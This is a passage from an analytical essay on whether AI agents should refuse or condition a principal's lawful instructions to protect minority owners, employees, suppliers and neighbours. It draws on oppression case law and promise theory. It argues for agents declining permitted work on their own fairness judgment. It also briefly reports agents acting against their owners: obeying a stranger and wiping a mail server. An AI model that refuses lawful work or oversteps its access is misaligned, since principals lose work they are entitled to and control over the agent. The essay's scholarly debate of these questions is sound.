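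The accountant's valuation makes the printing case unusually easy. TheLawyerMag reports that Landes had proposed a buyout at A$8.1 million, based on six times the company's earnings, and that the other two refused. Both sides later brought expert valuations to court, and the judge rejected them all. Without a reliable figure he could not order a buyout, so he appointed receivers to sell all of the company's shares together. If a judge with two sets of experts cannot settle on a value, an AI agent should propose an independent valuation rather than try to settle on one itself.

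The answer would change if the majority owner left the salary and dividends alone and just offered $200,000. The agent should then send the offer, since the minority owner could comfortably turn it down. The agent could also stop the salary if the minority owner had given up working. Lawyers Weekly's *Minority shareholder oppression lessons from Slea and Skytraders* describes a case in which an Australian court dismissed an oppression claim partly because a Mr Vickers, on the minority's side, had vacated his office and undermined the chief executive. The court thought the majority's actions were commercially justifiable. But giving up work would not justify stopping the dividends, because the minority owner gets those for owning shares.

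### Four other people the same owner could harm

Now suppose the person affected is an employee with no shares, who has worked at the printing company for twelve years. In January the majority owner told the staff that anyone who stayed through a difficult year would get a $15,000 bonus in December. The employee's contract says that bonuses are discretionary and go only to people still employed at the end of the year. In November the owner tells the agent to dismiss the employee before the bonus is due.

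If employment law allows this, the agent can arrange the dismissal provided the company no longer needs the employee, but it should not help the owner avoid the bonus. It should suggest either paying the bonus or delaying the dismissal until January. Unlike the minority owner, the employee has no capital stuck in the company and can't reasonably expect a job for life, but they have already done most of what the owner asked for in return for the bonus. If the owner had said nothing in January and had merely paid bonuses in earlier years, the agent should comply, because the employee would have had good reason to expect a bonus but no entitlement to one.

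A long-standing supplier has a weaker claim. For fifteen years one firm has sold the company $240,000 of packaging a year, under a contract that either side can end at any time. A rival offers the same goods for 5% less, and the owner tells the agent to switch today. The agent should look for a milder way to comply if it can, such as proposing three months' notice. This would give the supplier time to find other customers and cost the company $1,000 a month in lost savings, or $3,000 in total. If the owner insists on switching immediately, the agent should do it, because the supplier, as a business selling to another business, could have negotiated a notice period and didn't.

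The answer changes if the owner persuaded the supplier last spring to buy a $50,000 machine just to make the company's boxes, and spoke of years of future orders. The supplier spent that money because of an understanding the owner had encouraged, so the agent should decline to cancel the orders until the owner agrees to give reasonable notice or share the cost of the machine.

The other side in a negotiation can expect much less. Suppose the owner wants to buy a neighbouring warehouse, is willing to pay $500,000, and tells the agent to offer $400,000 without revealing the limit. The agent should comply. The seller knows buyers try to pay less than they can afford, and is free to refuse. The seller can expect the agent not to lie about the building's condition or back out of an agreed price, but the law already deals with most such conduct.

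The seller may be desperate for money, and the owner may know it. This still differs from the minority owner's situation, because the printing company did not cause the seller's difficulties. The majority owner cut off the minority owner's income and then made them a low offer.

Another reason for the agent to bargain hard is that one company might operate the agents on both sides of a sale, a possibility Kolt raises. If those agents bargained less hard to spare the other side, each customer would be paying for an agent that partly worked for the other customer.

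Finally, suppose the person affected is a stranger who lives nearby. The owner tells the agent to start the press at five in the morning to save $4,000 a year on electricity. The noise stays within the legal limit but wakes the neighbour. The agent should comply, because the owner has had no dealings with the neighbour and has accepted no understanding about quiet mornings. It might suggest closing the loading doors, but only because of its ordinary duty to limit side effects. If the owner had told residents, while seeking permission for the press, that it would stay off until seven, the neighbour could reasonably expect that, and the agent should decline to start it earlier.

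This result is uncomfortable, since years of broken sleep may be worse than losing a bonus. The test gives the least protection to the people who have had the least to do with the principal. This version of the test would also let an agent book the restaurant tables, because the reseller has never given the restaurant's regulars any reason to expect that tables would stay available. A tenant is likely to be better protected, because a long-time landlord has usually said and done things that the tenant could fairly rely on.

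### The premises of the transfer

The argument for applying the company-law standard to AI agents has four premises:

1. The duty binds the agent. Courts require the people who control a company not to defeat others' reasonable expectations unfairly, and an agent that carries out a controller's instructions has the same duty.
2. The person harmed has expectations that count, even if they own no part of the principal's business.
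3. Those expectations have fair content, so that protecting them protects the person from unfair treatment.
4. The agent can recognise those expectations from the information it has when it must act.

If all four are true, an agent that carries out the majority owner's plan breaches a duty of its own, and it should limit or refuse the instruction even though no law forbids it.

Each premise can fail separately. Someone could accept that the majority owner is acting unfairly but think that only the owner is responsible for it. Rhee regards legal personhood as a precondition for an AI system to manage a firm, and by that standard current agents may have no legal duties to breach. A developer could still train agents to behave as if the duty bound them. But this would be the developer's own policy, and the developer would have to answer the objection that a private company has no authority to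 decide which lawful instructions are unfair.

The cases of the neighbour and the diner raise doubts about whether a complete stranger has expectations that count. The third premise can fail even in a long relationship. A landlord who raises the rent by 15% every year teaches tenants to expect another 15%, and an agent that protected only this expectation would help the landlord at the tenants' expense. The fourth premise would fail if agents often misread relationships, as ChatGPT did when it treated Landes as an employee.

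All four premises are in dispute for the neighbour, but fewer are for the 30 percent owner. In many places, judges have already decided that a minority owner's expectations count and have worked out much of what those expectations include. The argument for the 30 percent owner therefore depends mainly on whether the duty binds the agent and whether the agent can apply it.

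## Whether the duty passes from the controller to the agent

In an oppression case, the minority owner sues the company or the people who control it, and not normally the bookkeeper who stopped the minority owner's salary on the majority's orders. An AI agent that runs the payroll looks more like the bookkeeper than the majority owner, so it is not obvious that the majority owner's duty should limit what the agent does. Judges have had similar doubts about company directors and lawyers, who also act for someone else.

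### Directors who act for the company

*Wilson v. Alharayeri*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2017, concerned Ramzi Alharayeri, the chief executive and a major shareholder of Wi2Wi, a maker of Wi-Fi modules. According to a summary by the Court's registry, the company kept running short of cash and in 2007 considered merging with another business. Alharayeri separately negotiated to sell that business his own shares, because he had money problems too. He resigned when the board found out and objected. The merger fell through, and the board raised money by issuing notes convertible into shares. It never converted Alharayeri's preferred shares into common shares, although he asked it to, and his proportion of the common shares fell sharply.

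Alharayeri sued the directors personally. The trial judge held two of the four liable, and Mondaq's *Lesson to Directors* puts the damages at $648,310. One of the two, Andrus Wilson, appealed to the Supreme Court, which unanimously upheld the order. The Court held that a director must pay only if the oppression is properly attributable to that director and personal liability is fitting in all the circumstances. Mondaq's *SCC Confirms Directors Can Be Personally Liable in Cases of Oppression* explains that oppression is attributable to directors who cause it by using or failing to use their powers.

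Wilson met both conditions. Mondaq's *When Can Directors Be Personally Liable for Oppressive Conduct?* reports that he led the board discussions that left Alharayeri's shares unconverted and benefited personally. The Court treated personal benefit and bad faith as typical signs that a director should be personally liable, but required neither. For instance, a director who punishes a shareholder out of spite may be liable without gaining anything.

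An AI agent gains nothing from a squeeze-out, but under *Wilson* that alone would not excuse it. Directors, however, have powers of their own. Wilson could have argued for converting the shares, whereas a bookkeeper who leaves them unconverted is only following the board's decision. An agent that runs the payroll is like the bookkeeper, but an agent that the owner allows to decide who receives a dividend is closer to Wilson. A court would achieve nothing by ordering either agent to pay compensation, because neither has any money.

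### Lawyers who help with a squeeze-out

In *Granewich v. Harding* (1999), the Oregon Supreme Court dealt with helpers who had no vote in the company. The case had not gone to trial, so the court had to assume that William Granewich's allegations were true. He and two others each owned a third of Founders Funding Group. All three worked for the same low pay, on the understanding that their jobs were permanent and they would eventually earn much more. When the business became profitable, the other two told Granewich at a meeting in May 1993 that he was no longer a director, an executive or an employee.

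The two then hired a lawyer and his firm on the company's behalf. The lawyers allegedly agreed to help squeeze Granewich out, knowing that this would breach the fiduciary duties the majority owed him. They wrote him two letters containing statements they knew to be false, and helped the majority call special meetings, amend the by-laws and dilute his shares. The Oregon Court of Appeals recorded that a new share issue cut his stake from a third to under ten percent.

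The Court of Appeals had rejected the claim against the lawyers because they owed Granewich no fiduciary duty themselves. The Oregon Supreme Court disagreed and adopted a rule from a standard summary of American tort law, under which people are liable if they know that someone else's conduct is a breach of duty and give that person substantial help or encouragement. The helper need not owe the victim a duty. The court compared the lawyers to a driver who takes four robbers to a house, waits outside and drives them away. The driver is liable for everything the robbers did, but only if he knew what they were planning.

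This is the best precedent for making a controller's unfairness the agent's concern, but the majority's duty does not pass to the helper. The helper has a separate, narrower duty not to help knowingly with a breach. An AI agent that stopped one owner's salary without knowing about the rest of the plan would not violate that duty.

A controller could take advantage of this. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a hypothetical AI agent that divides a terrorist attack into harmless-looking errands, such as buying a backpack, and hires people who don't know their purpose. It concludes that responsibility passes up to whoever coordinates the crime. A majority owner could similarly divide a squeeze-out, using one agent to end the salary, another to stop the dividends and a third to send the low offer. The owner would still be answerable in court, but no agent would have enough information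 to recognize the squeeze-out and refuse.

It therefore matters whether a helper must actually know about the breach or can be liable for failing to notice it. *See No Fiduciary, Hear No Fiduciary* (2016) identifies the lawyer's knowledge of the client's fiduciary relationship as a key element of these claims, and finds that courts take two approaches. The Oregon court's main rule required knowledge, but the court also cited a treatise on trusts that would hold a trustee's agent liable if the agent "should have known". A developer of AI agents has good reason to adopt the stricter "should have known" standard, because if only actual knowledge counted, the easiest way to comply would be to build agents that never looked at the wider plan.

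### The privilege in *Reynolds v. Schrock*

Seven years later, the same court gave lawyers much more protection. Bennardo (2008), in *The Tort of Aiding and Advising?*, recounts *Reynolds v. Schrock* (2006), in which the co-owners of two pieces of land had settled a lawsuit. Under the settlement, Reynolds would give Schrock his share of the first property. They would then sell the second, and Reynolds would keep the proceeds. If it sold for less than $500,000, Schrock would pay the difference, with the first property as security.

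Reynolds handed over his share. Schrock's lawyer, Markley, then advised her that nothing in the agreement stopped her from selling the first property straight away. She sold it secretly with Markley's help. On Markley's advice, she then withdrew her consent to the sale of the second property, alleging that Reynolds had broken the agreement. This left Reynolds without security and with land he could not sell.

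Reynolds sued Schrock for breach of fiduciary duty and Markley for assisting it. Schrock settled, and the court ruled in Markley's favour. It held that lawyers have a privilege against such claims unless the plaintiff proves that they acted outside the lawyer-client relationship. Lawyers lose this privilege if their conduct has nothing to do with representing the client, if they act only for themselves and against the client's interest, or if they help with a crime or fraud. The court reasoned that people need lawyers to use the legal system, and that lawyers who feared lawsuits from the other side might put their own interests before their clients'.

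The privilege can cover extensive help. In *Fuentes v. Tillett* (Oregon Court of Appeals, 2014), an aunt had managed nearly $600,000 for a girl whose mother had died. The girl and her sister later accused the aunt of misusing the money. They said the aunt's lawyer had controlled the account, signed her checks without a proper record of her spending, and helped her borrow from the fund. Although the sisters could still pursue the aunt, the court held that they had no claim against the lawyer, even if he had actively assisted a breach of duty, because he had acted for his client and his conduct did not fall within the crime or fraud exception.

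The Oregon Supreme Court reconciled its two decisions by explaining that the lawyers in *Granewich* acted outside their proper role. Bennardo doubts this explanation, because in 1999 the court did not treat that fact as decisive and called their status as lawyers "irrelevant". But the court used that word only after accepting the allegation that the squeeze-out was not part of any legitimate work for the company. The decisions are therefore easier to reconcile than Bennardo suggests, but they leave unclear when a lawyer who carries out a majority owner's plan has acted outside that role.

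Bennardo would give lawyers no exception, because the privilege hurts identifiable people while its benefits are spread across society, and because lawyers are already held responsible for helping with fraud. Other American courts have mostly been reluctant to go that far. A Texas court protected lawyers much as Oregon did. A South Dakota court indicated that a lawyer who merely writes down what the client wants has not given substantial assistance.

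A majority owner accused of oppression should be able to get frank advice and a vigorous defence. But if professionals were never held responsible for the result, the owner could pay one to design and carry out a squeeze-out at no risk to the professional.

Bennardo describes the view of Geoffrey Hazard, an American scholar of legal ethics, who thought that a lawyer for someone who owes fiduciary duties should treat the people owed those duties as "derivative" clients and disobey instructions that would wrongfully harm them. This would not apply once the fiduciary and those people were openly opposed, for example in a lawsuit over the fiduciary's conduct. The American Bar Association took the opposite view, that the lawyer owes these people only what a lawyer owes any outsider.

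Hazard's approach suits the agent at the printing company. The agent could explain the majority owner's legal position, or draft a defence if the minority owner sued, without holding anything back for the minority owner's sake. It should not stop the dividends to force a cheap sale. *Granewich* suggests another reason to refuse. In that case, the company had hired the lawyers, and according to the complaint it had no legitimate interest in which owner won. If the printing company is the agent's principal, the majority owner is misusing the company's agent against a co-owner, and the agent can refuse out of loyalty to the company. This argument doesn't help a tenant, because the landlord who gives the harmful order is also the agent's principal.

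In Oregon, anyone who knowingly helps with a breach of fiduciary duty is liable in tort. A law-following AI that treated tort law as binding should therefore refuse to take part in a squeeze-out like Granewich's, even without the expectations test. The test adds more where a statute lets courts correct unfairness but does not clearly make helpers liable for it. A helper is liable only for assisting a breach of someone else's duty. The reseller owes the diner no duty, so an agent that books the tables is not assisting a breach.

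### When the helper is software

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues object to using agency law for software at all. They argue that its duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience assume an agent with "organic judgment" and "self-protective motives". A human agent can sense a risk, recognise the limits of their knowledge and decide to check with the principal. Like Kolt, Cheong and colleagues doubt that the threat of punishment can make an AI agent careful, so they think developers and users must supply all of its caution through training and instructions.

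Some AI agents have shown strikingly poor judgment. In one case that Cheong and colleagues cite, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before acting on a stranger's request about files, then did what the stranger asked anyway. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Cheong and colleagues also cite tests of 14 leading agents, whose reliability improved less than their accuracy over 18 months. Better models may fix much of this, but they will not supply the missing motives, because a more capable agent still has no savings to lose.

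*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that legal sanctions can influence an AI agent, even one that fears nothing. A competent agent pursuing a goal would avoid harmful conduct if the penalty set the goal back by more than the conduct advanced it. But the law would have to identify which agent misbehaved, since penalising a different one would deter nobody. On this view, an agent told to buy the minority owner's shares cheaply might avoid a squeeze-out because a court could reverse it. It would have little reason to hold back, though, if it worked out that the minority owner couldn't afford to sue.

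Cheong and colleagues also point out that several companies shape an AI agent's behavior along with its user, so it is hard to say who the principal is or who caused a harm. This does not show that agents should simply obey their users. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, warns that complete loyalty to one user would produce the "AI henchmen" that worry O'Keefe and colleagues. It also stresses that programming an AI agent to act dutifully does not give it a legal duty.

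That last point is correct, but it is less of a problem for the expectations test than it seems. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that AI agents taking consequential actions will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* distinguishes designing systems that comply with legal rules from amending the law so that it binds those systems. Developers can design compliant systems without waiting for legislators to amend the law. The expectations test can therefore be a design rule, with the developer training the agent to refuse certain kinds of help even if the agent has no legal duty of its own.

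Cheong and colleagues come close to this themselves when they write that if an agent's caution has to come from outside, a legal duty turns into a "design specification" that somebody must work out in advance. They see this as a difficulty because nobody can foresee every situation. The expectations test reduces the difficulty by specifying which questions the agent should consider and letting the answers depend on the facts. But it relies heavily on the agent's judgment, which Cheong and colleagues doubt.

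Treating the test as a design rule changes the first premise to the claim that developers have good reason to build agents that will not help a controller unfairly defeat other people's expectations. *Granewich* supports this by analogy. If a law firm should not knowingly help one client with a squeeze-out, a developer should hesitate to supply such help to every customer. The analogy is imperfect because the lawyers allegedly knew about Granewich, while a developer usually knows nothing about the particular people its agent will affect. But the developer does know that some customers will use the agent against co-owners and tenants, and it can prepare for that when training the model.

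The law may eventually add some pressure on developers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises proposals to hold them liable for defective design, or to make them give up profits unjustly earned at others' expense. It also notes that no established doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents. A defective design claim would be especially uncertain when the agent worked as intended and the victim lost only money.

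Such liability would bring back the problem that worried the court in *Reynolds*. An AI agent is not distracted from its principal's interests by a fear of lawsuits, but its developer's fear of them can affect how the agent is trained. A developer that had to pay whenever a customer used its agent unfairly would probably train the agent to refuse anything doubtful, including much of the legitimate help that majority owners need. Limiting liability to cases where the agent substantially helped with a wrong and had enough information to recognise it would reduce this risk.

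### Power that nobody granted

An agent that judges its principal's instructions also has some power over the principal. The judge in *Kaplan v. Spocket* held a public office, heard both sides and gave reasons a higher court could review. An AI agent has no such office, and the company that trained it answers to its customers and investors. A majority owner can replace a bookkeeper who refuses an order, but if thousands of firms ran their payrolls on the same model, its developer's idea of fairness would affect all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that elected legislators, not AI companies, should set such limits, and their argument applies fully here.

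The agent's judgment may also favour the wrong side. *Blind Refusal* (2026) finds that language models refuse to help users evade "unjust, absurd, and illegitimate rules". In a company, the majority often writes the rules, so such a model might refuse to help a minority owner get around a by-law that the majority had passed the week before to exclude them. Training the model to refuse more often could therefore hurt the people the expectations test is meant to protect.

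One answer is to let the principal override the agent's objections. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes that a machine able to reject commands will have a command structure through which the user can do this. An override would work well when the agent had misunderstood the situation. But it would not protect the minority owner, because the majority owner would override the refusal, just as a user can waive the duty on side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec.

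A better arrangement would tie the override to the unfairness itself. The printing company's agent already delays the dismissal until the majority owner agrees to make a fair offer, and it could also go ahead if a court had approved the plan. These conditions would be much like those a judge might impose, and the owner could read them in advance if the developer published them. An owner who thought them wrong could still make the payments and write the letters without the agent.

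Complete obedience also gives a controlling owner power that nobody granted. A majority owner who planned a squeeze-out used to need other people's cooperation. The bookkeeper might have objected, and the lawyer might have worried about being sued, as Oregon lawyers had reason to after Granewich's case. An agent that carries out every lawful order removes both obstacles. O'Keefe and colleagues see a larger version of this danger in governments staffed by AI agents. A developer that chooses obedience changes the balance of power between owners, even though it does not have to decide what is fair in each dispute.

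Withholding help is a more limited power than intervening. An agent that only refuses does not freeze the majority owner's bank account, write to the minority owner or report anyone to the authorities. Many employees have the same power to refuse, and most people would not say that an accountant who declines to prepare an unfair offer has taken control of the company. But the accountant risks losing the job, which discourages frivolous refusals. An AI agent does not face that risk, so its developer would have to check how often it refuses and whether it has good reasons.

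The objection from unauthorised power is strongest where public authorities have already considered the question and decided against minority owners. In *Ritchie v. Rupe*, the Texas Supreme Court declined to recognise a general claim for oppression. An agent that refused a Texas majority owner's instructions because they were oppressive in the New York sense would be enforcing a claim that the court had rejected. In New York, the same refusal would support a rule that judges had made. Developers also sell their agents in countries with quite different legal systems, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for relying heavily on the common law and leaving out civil, religious and customary law.

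The agent should therefore refuse only where local law recognises the wrong, and elsewhere should suggest a fairer course and leave the decision to the owner. Minority owners in Texas would get less protection than those in New York, as they already do in court. Oppression law rarely settles whether tenants, employees or suppliers have been wronged, wherever they are. An agent that protects them by refusing a lawful instruction usually does so on its developer's authority alone, so the developer needs an independent reason to think that these groups' expectations count.

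## Whose expectations count and what makes them reasonable

A developer who wants an AI agent to protect tenants, employees and neighbours as well as minority owners has to defend two of the premises behind the expectations test. The first is that outsiders' expectations count even though outsiders own no part of the principal's business. The second is that what outsiders can reasonably expect amounts to fair treatment, since otherwise protecting their expectations would do them little good.

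### Why strangers are a harder case

Moll works out what a minority owner can expect by imagining the bargain that reasonable investors would have struck at the start of the venture if they had discussed the limits of the majority's power. This works because people founded the venture together. The 30 percent owner of the printing company put in $150,000 and the majority owner accepted it, so it makes sense to ask on what terms. Even owners who inherited their shares hold part of something that people founded on some understanding. The reseller and the diner never founded anything together, so a bargain between them would be entirely made up.

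A majority owner can also avoid these duties by turning the money down, or by making clear beforehand that a job does not come with the shares. A stranger's expectations are not enough to create a duty, because people could then gain a claim on someone just by expecting something of them. When a new bakery opens, the old baker expects to keep the street's customers, and a family beside an empty plot expects to keep its view, but neither the new baker nor the plot's owner encouraged those expectations. An agent that protected them would mostly be protecting whatever was there first.

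This argument is convincing for expectations that strangers form on their own. It is much weaker when the principal encouraged the expectation, which a principal can do without any shared venture.

### When raising an expectation creates a duty

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of promises requires no existing relationship. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river. Each has lost a hunting weapon, which now lies at the other's feet. Scanlon argues that they can bind themselves to return the weapons, even though they share no custom of promising or any other institution. On this view, breaking a promise wrongs the person who received it, and is one of a wider group of wrongs that involve misleading people about what you will do.

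In *Scanlon's Principle M*, Lee sets out one member of the family in full. Principle M forbids getting someone to do something by leading them to expect a return you don't intend to give, if you can foresee that they will lose significantly by it. Principle F covers promises. Suppose you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, knowing they want to be sure of it and meaning to assure them, and all of this is out in the open between you. You must then do it, unless they release you or you have a special justification.

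Principle F fits the printing company's employee well because the staff wanted to be sure of the December bonus and everyone knew why the owner had offered it. It also fits the neighbours if the owner assured them that the press would stay off until seven. Neither the staff nor the neighbours own any part of the company.

Some of Scanlon's other principles demand less. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that under these principles, someone who has raised an expectation may correct it with a warning or compensate the other person for the loss, instead of doing what that person expects. These principles fit the case of the supplier who bought a machine to make the company's boxes, because the owner encouraged the purchase but never promised to buy boxes indefinitely.

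Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, argues that Principle F demands too much. In his example, Jacob is in his last year of high school, and his father is afraid that he will join the army. Jacob reassures him by listing his reasons not to enlist, but makes no promise. He objects to the war, he keeps getting shin splints, and he plans to go to university with the love of his life. Then the relationship ends, a close friend dies in the fighting, and Jacob decides to enlist. He seems to have met every condition of Principle F, but Lewinsohn thinks he does not owe it to his father to stay out of the army, though he would if he had promised.

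The example matters for AI agents because people in control often explain their plans. A landlord might reassure a nervous tenant that she won't sell the flat, since her son wants to live there one day. If the son moves abroad and the landlord tells her agent to put the flat up for sale, Lewinsohn's argument suggests that the agent can list it. The agent should probably still suggest warning the tenant early, because the landlord knew the tenant would plan around that reassurance.

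Principle M also gives the restaurant a better claim than it had before. A restaurant holds a table because its staff expect whoever booked it to come. If a reseller books twenty tables and can sell only twelve, the staff will hold eight tables that nobody will use. Making such bookings is close to what Principle M forbids, so the agent should decline to make them unless the restaurant knows they are for resale. Riedl and Desai recommend much the same disclosure for a different reason. Principle M gives the diner no claim, because the reseller never led the diner to expect anything.

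### Norms that fill gaps in instructions

Some expectations don't depend on anything the principal has said or done. Pedestrians expect drivers not to run them over, and sellers expect buyers not to lie about who they are. Breakey, writing for Griffith University's Law Futures Centre, argues that certain common types of expectation can create moral duties even without reciprocity or tacit consent. If so, a principal may owe some duties to strangers they have never dealt with.

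Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest how an AI agent could take account of such norms. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, courts can't verify everything, and drafting takes time and money. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may have no clause about a hurricane destroying the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives developers give AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons, so errors in them are routine and not just the result of bad engineering. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends this argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to cover every possible pair of input and output.

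Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. It trains in an empty room, but when it starts work there is a vase of water in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker whose contract mentioned only the boxes would walk around the vase. The worker knows that the job has implied terms, which courts and customs supply, and that breaking the vase could mean losing pay, reputation or self-respect.

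Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to predict in this way what a community would treat as wrong, and to count that against an action. They don't want developers to build in one community's norms, because norms vary too much from place to place. They also distinguish predicting norms from learning individual preferences, since a norm belongs to a group.

The worker avoids the vase no matter who owns it, so this approach could protect strangers. But like OpenAI's duty on side effects, it works best against harm that the principal has overlooked, and the reseller already knows about the harm. An agent could still refuse if the community clearly condemned reselling tables, but people disagree about it, and by refusing, the agent would be enforcing a norm against its own principal.

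When nearly everyone agrees on a norm, the law often enforces it too. Fraud law covers much serious deception, and negligence law covers much careless endangerment. An agent that follows the law would therefore already avoid most of the conduct that strangers can most clearly expect others to avoid, so the expectations test adds little protection for a complete stranger.

It adds more when the principal has given an informal assurance that no court would enforce, or takes part in an arrangement that depends on everyone's restraint. Suppose a town lets residents book its tennis courts for free and has never set a limit, because nobody has booked more than two hours a week. A resident who has played there for years tells an agent to take every evening slot as soon as booking opens. No rule forbids this, but the resident has benefited from other people's restraint, and those people can fairly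 expect the same in return. The agent should book the usual two hours. An agent would have no such reason to protect the diner, or a neighbour who had heard nothing from the owner about quiet mornings.

### Predictions and entitlements

A manager may predict that an employee will be late on Monday and still expect them to be on time, meaning that they ought to be. Philosophers call the first a predictive expectation and the second a normative one. Lord Hoffmann drew a similar distinction in *O'Neill v Phillips*. An agent should protect normative expectations rather than predictive ones.

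But it can't ignore predictions altogether, because past practice is often the best evidence of what people have agreed to. Ten years of proportional dividends suggest that both owners of the printing company thought the money came with the shares. Those dividends were a burden on the person in control, and a controller who repeatedly accepts a burden may do so because they recognise a duty. Repeatedly imposing a burden on somebody else is no evidence of what that person is owed, so ten years of steep rent increases suggest only that the landlord wanted more rent and the tenant didn't move.

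### The circularity objection

Even normative expectations may change as people get used to bad treatment. If enough landlords, employers and majority owners use AI agents to act harshly, the people they affect may stop thinking they are entitled to better. A test based on reasonable expectations would then protect these people less as their treatment got worse.

American lawyers have argued about this problem for decades in privacy law. Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), police surveillance counts as a search, which usually requires a warrant, if it invades an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Marinotti's *Escaping Circularity* sets out the common criticism that this test is circular, because courts are said to base their decisions on society's expectations, and society to base its expectations on what courts decide.

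In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court allowed police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. The National Constitution Center's *Administering the Fourth Amendment in the Digital Age* quotes the Court's doubt that people generally expect those numbers to be private. But the Court also imagined that the government might announce on national television that it would enter homes without warrants, after which people might no longer expect any privacy at home. The Court said that judges in such a case should ask what people are entitled to expect.

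Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, used *Riley v. California* to test whether the public's expectations follow court decisions. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled on June 25, 2014, that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprisingly broad, and two of the three main television networks led their evening news with it.

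Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed American adults once before the ruling and three times after it. Participants imagined police arresting someone for possessing cocaine or attempting murder. They considered searches of the person's phone, such as reading text messages, and physical searches, such as opening a backpack. For each search, they said whether the person would reasonably expect police to do it, which is mainly a question about what is likely to happen. They also said whether the Constitution allowed it without a warrant. In the results below, higher scores on the five-point scale mean people expected more privacy.

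| | Two weeks before | One week after | About one year after | About two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Expected privacy, phone searches | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Expected privacy, physical searches | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| Physical searches thought to need a warrant | 48% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

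Expectations about phones rose slightly after the ruling, but a year later they were back where they had started. The changes for physical searches were not statistically significant. The rise came entirely from the 40% of people in the second survey who said they had heard of the ruling. They scored 3.19 for phone searches, against 2.88 for the rest. Expectations about related kinds of surveillance, such as tracking a car by GPS, did not rise.

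At the end of the later surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told people about the ruling and repeated the questions about phones. Among those who hadn't known about it, the average score rose from 2.83 to 3.67. Kugler and Strahilevitz think people were largely repeating what the survey had just told them, so studies that use only this method could make expectations look much more changeable than they are.

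These results are good evidence that one announcement, even a famous one, does not reset what people expect, but they are less reassuring about AI agents. *Riley* gave people more protection, whereas a harsh landlord takes something away, and Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that people might react differently to a loss. They also point out that the public doesn't see most police searches and so has little chance to get used to them. Tenants do notice rent increases and ignored repair requests, so they could get used to them.

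Some expectations in the surveys did fall. The average score for whether police would violate people's reasonable expectations by secretly turning on a suspect's webcam dropped from 4.03 in the first survey to 3.75 two years later. *Riley* can't have caused this drop, so something else must have changed people's answers. However, people can evidently live with a practice for a long time without accepting it. Kugler and Strahilevitz cite earlier research by Slobogin and Schumacher, who found that people still considered police searches of bank records highly intrusive after courts had allowed them for many years.

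### Ways out of the circle

Critics of Scanlon find a similar circle in his account of promises. If you promise to mow my lawn, Principle F obliges you to do it because I expect you to, but I expect you to because you are obliged. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that Scanlon tries to break the circle by starting from a different wrong, misleading people about your intentions. If I believe you take this wrong seriously, I have a reason to trust you before any duty to keep the promise arises.

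The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace don't think this is enough. They argue that the social practice of promising has to supply the first reason for trust. In *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, van Roojen defends Scanlon by arguing that the trust and the duty can arise at the same moment, so neither has to come first. Scanlon's own solution is the most useful for an AI agent because it starts from a norm that doesn't depend on how much the other person trusts the controller.

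The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes another of Scanlon's cases, in which a friend has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If promises were binding only because they create expectations, this friend's promises would not be binding. Nicholas Southwood and Daniel Friedrich answer that a promise binds because it invites others to trust the person making it, even if nobody does. A landlord who ignored five repair requests and promises to deal with the sixth must therefore do so, even if the tenant has stopped believing her.

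Based on these ideas, an agent could start from general norms against deception and exploitation, then add whatever the controller has promised or encouraged people to rely on. The controller's past conduct could therefore add to what other people are entitled to expect, but harsh conduct couldn't reduce it. Even if every landlord in a city neglected repairs, tenants would be just as entitled to them.

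The drawback is that somebody must first decide what people are entitled to expect. If the developer decides, O'Keefe and colleagues' objection to companies making rules for everyone applies again. Developers could reduce the problem by surveying the people affected, for example by asking both tenants and landlords what a landlord owes a tenant. Courts offer little guidance on how to do this because few of them have embraced empirical research on privacy expectations (Scott-Hayward and Fradella, 2025).

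A fixed starting point can also protect too much. *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2024) suggests that courts might stop police from using a new technology that later becomes common everywhere else. Similarly, an agent might refuse to let a landlord install remote-controlled heating because tenants once found it intrusive, even after most of them had come to like it. Developers would have to repeat their surveys and check whether people had accepted a practice or merely given up complaining.

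### A controller who warns people to expect nothing

Suppose the printing company's majority owner writes to the minority owner that, from next month, nobody should count on dividends, a salary or a fair price for their shares. The minority owner can no longer predict fair treatment. If that ended the protection, any controller could avoid the test by sending a letter, much like the government in the Supreme Court's television example.

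Thomsen explains that people can easily avoid Scanlon's Principle F by qualifying what they say, for instance by adding that they may change their mind. But the qualification has to come with the assurance, so it does not help someone who gave an unqualified assurance years ago and has already benefited from it.

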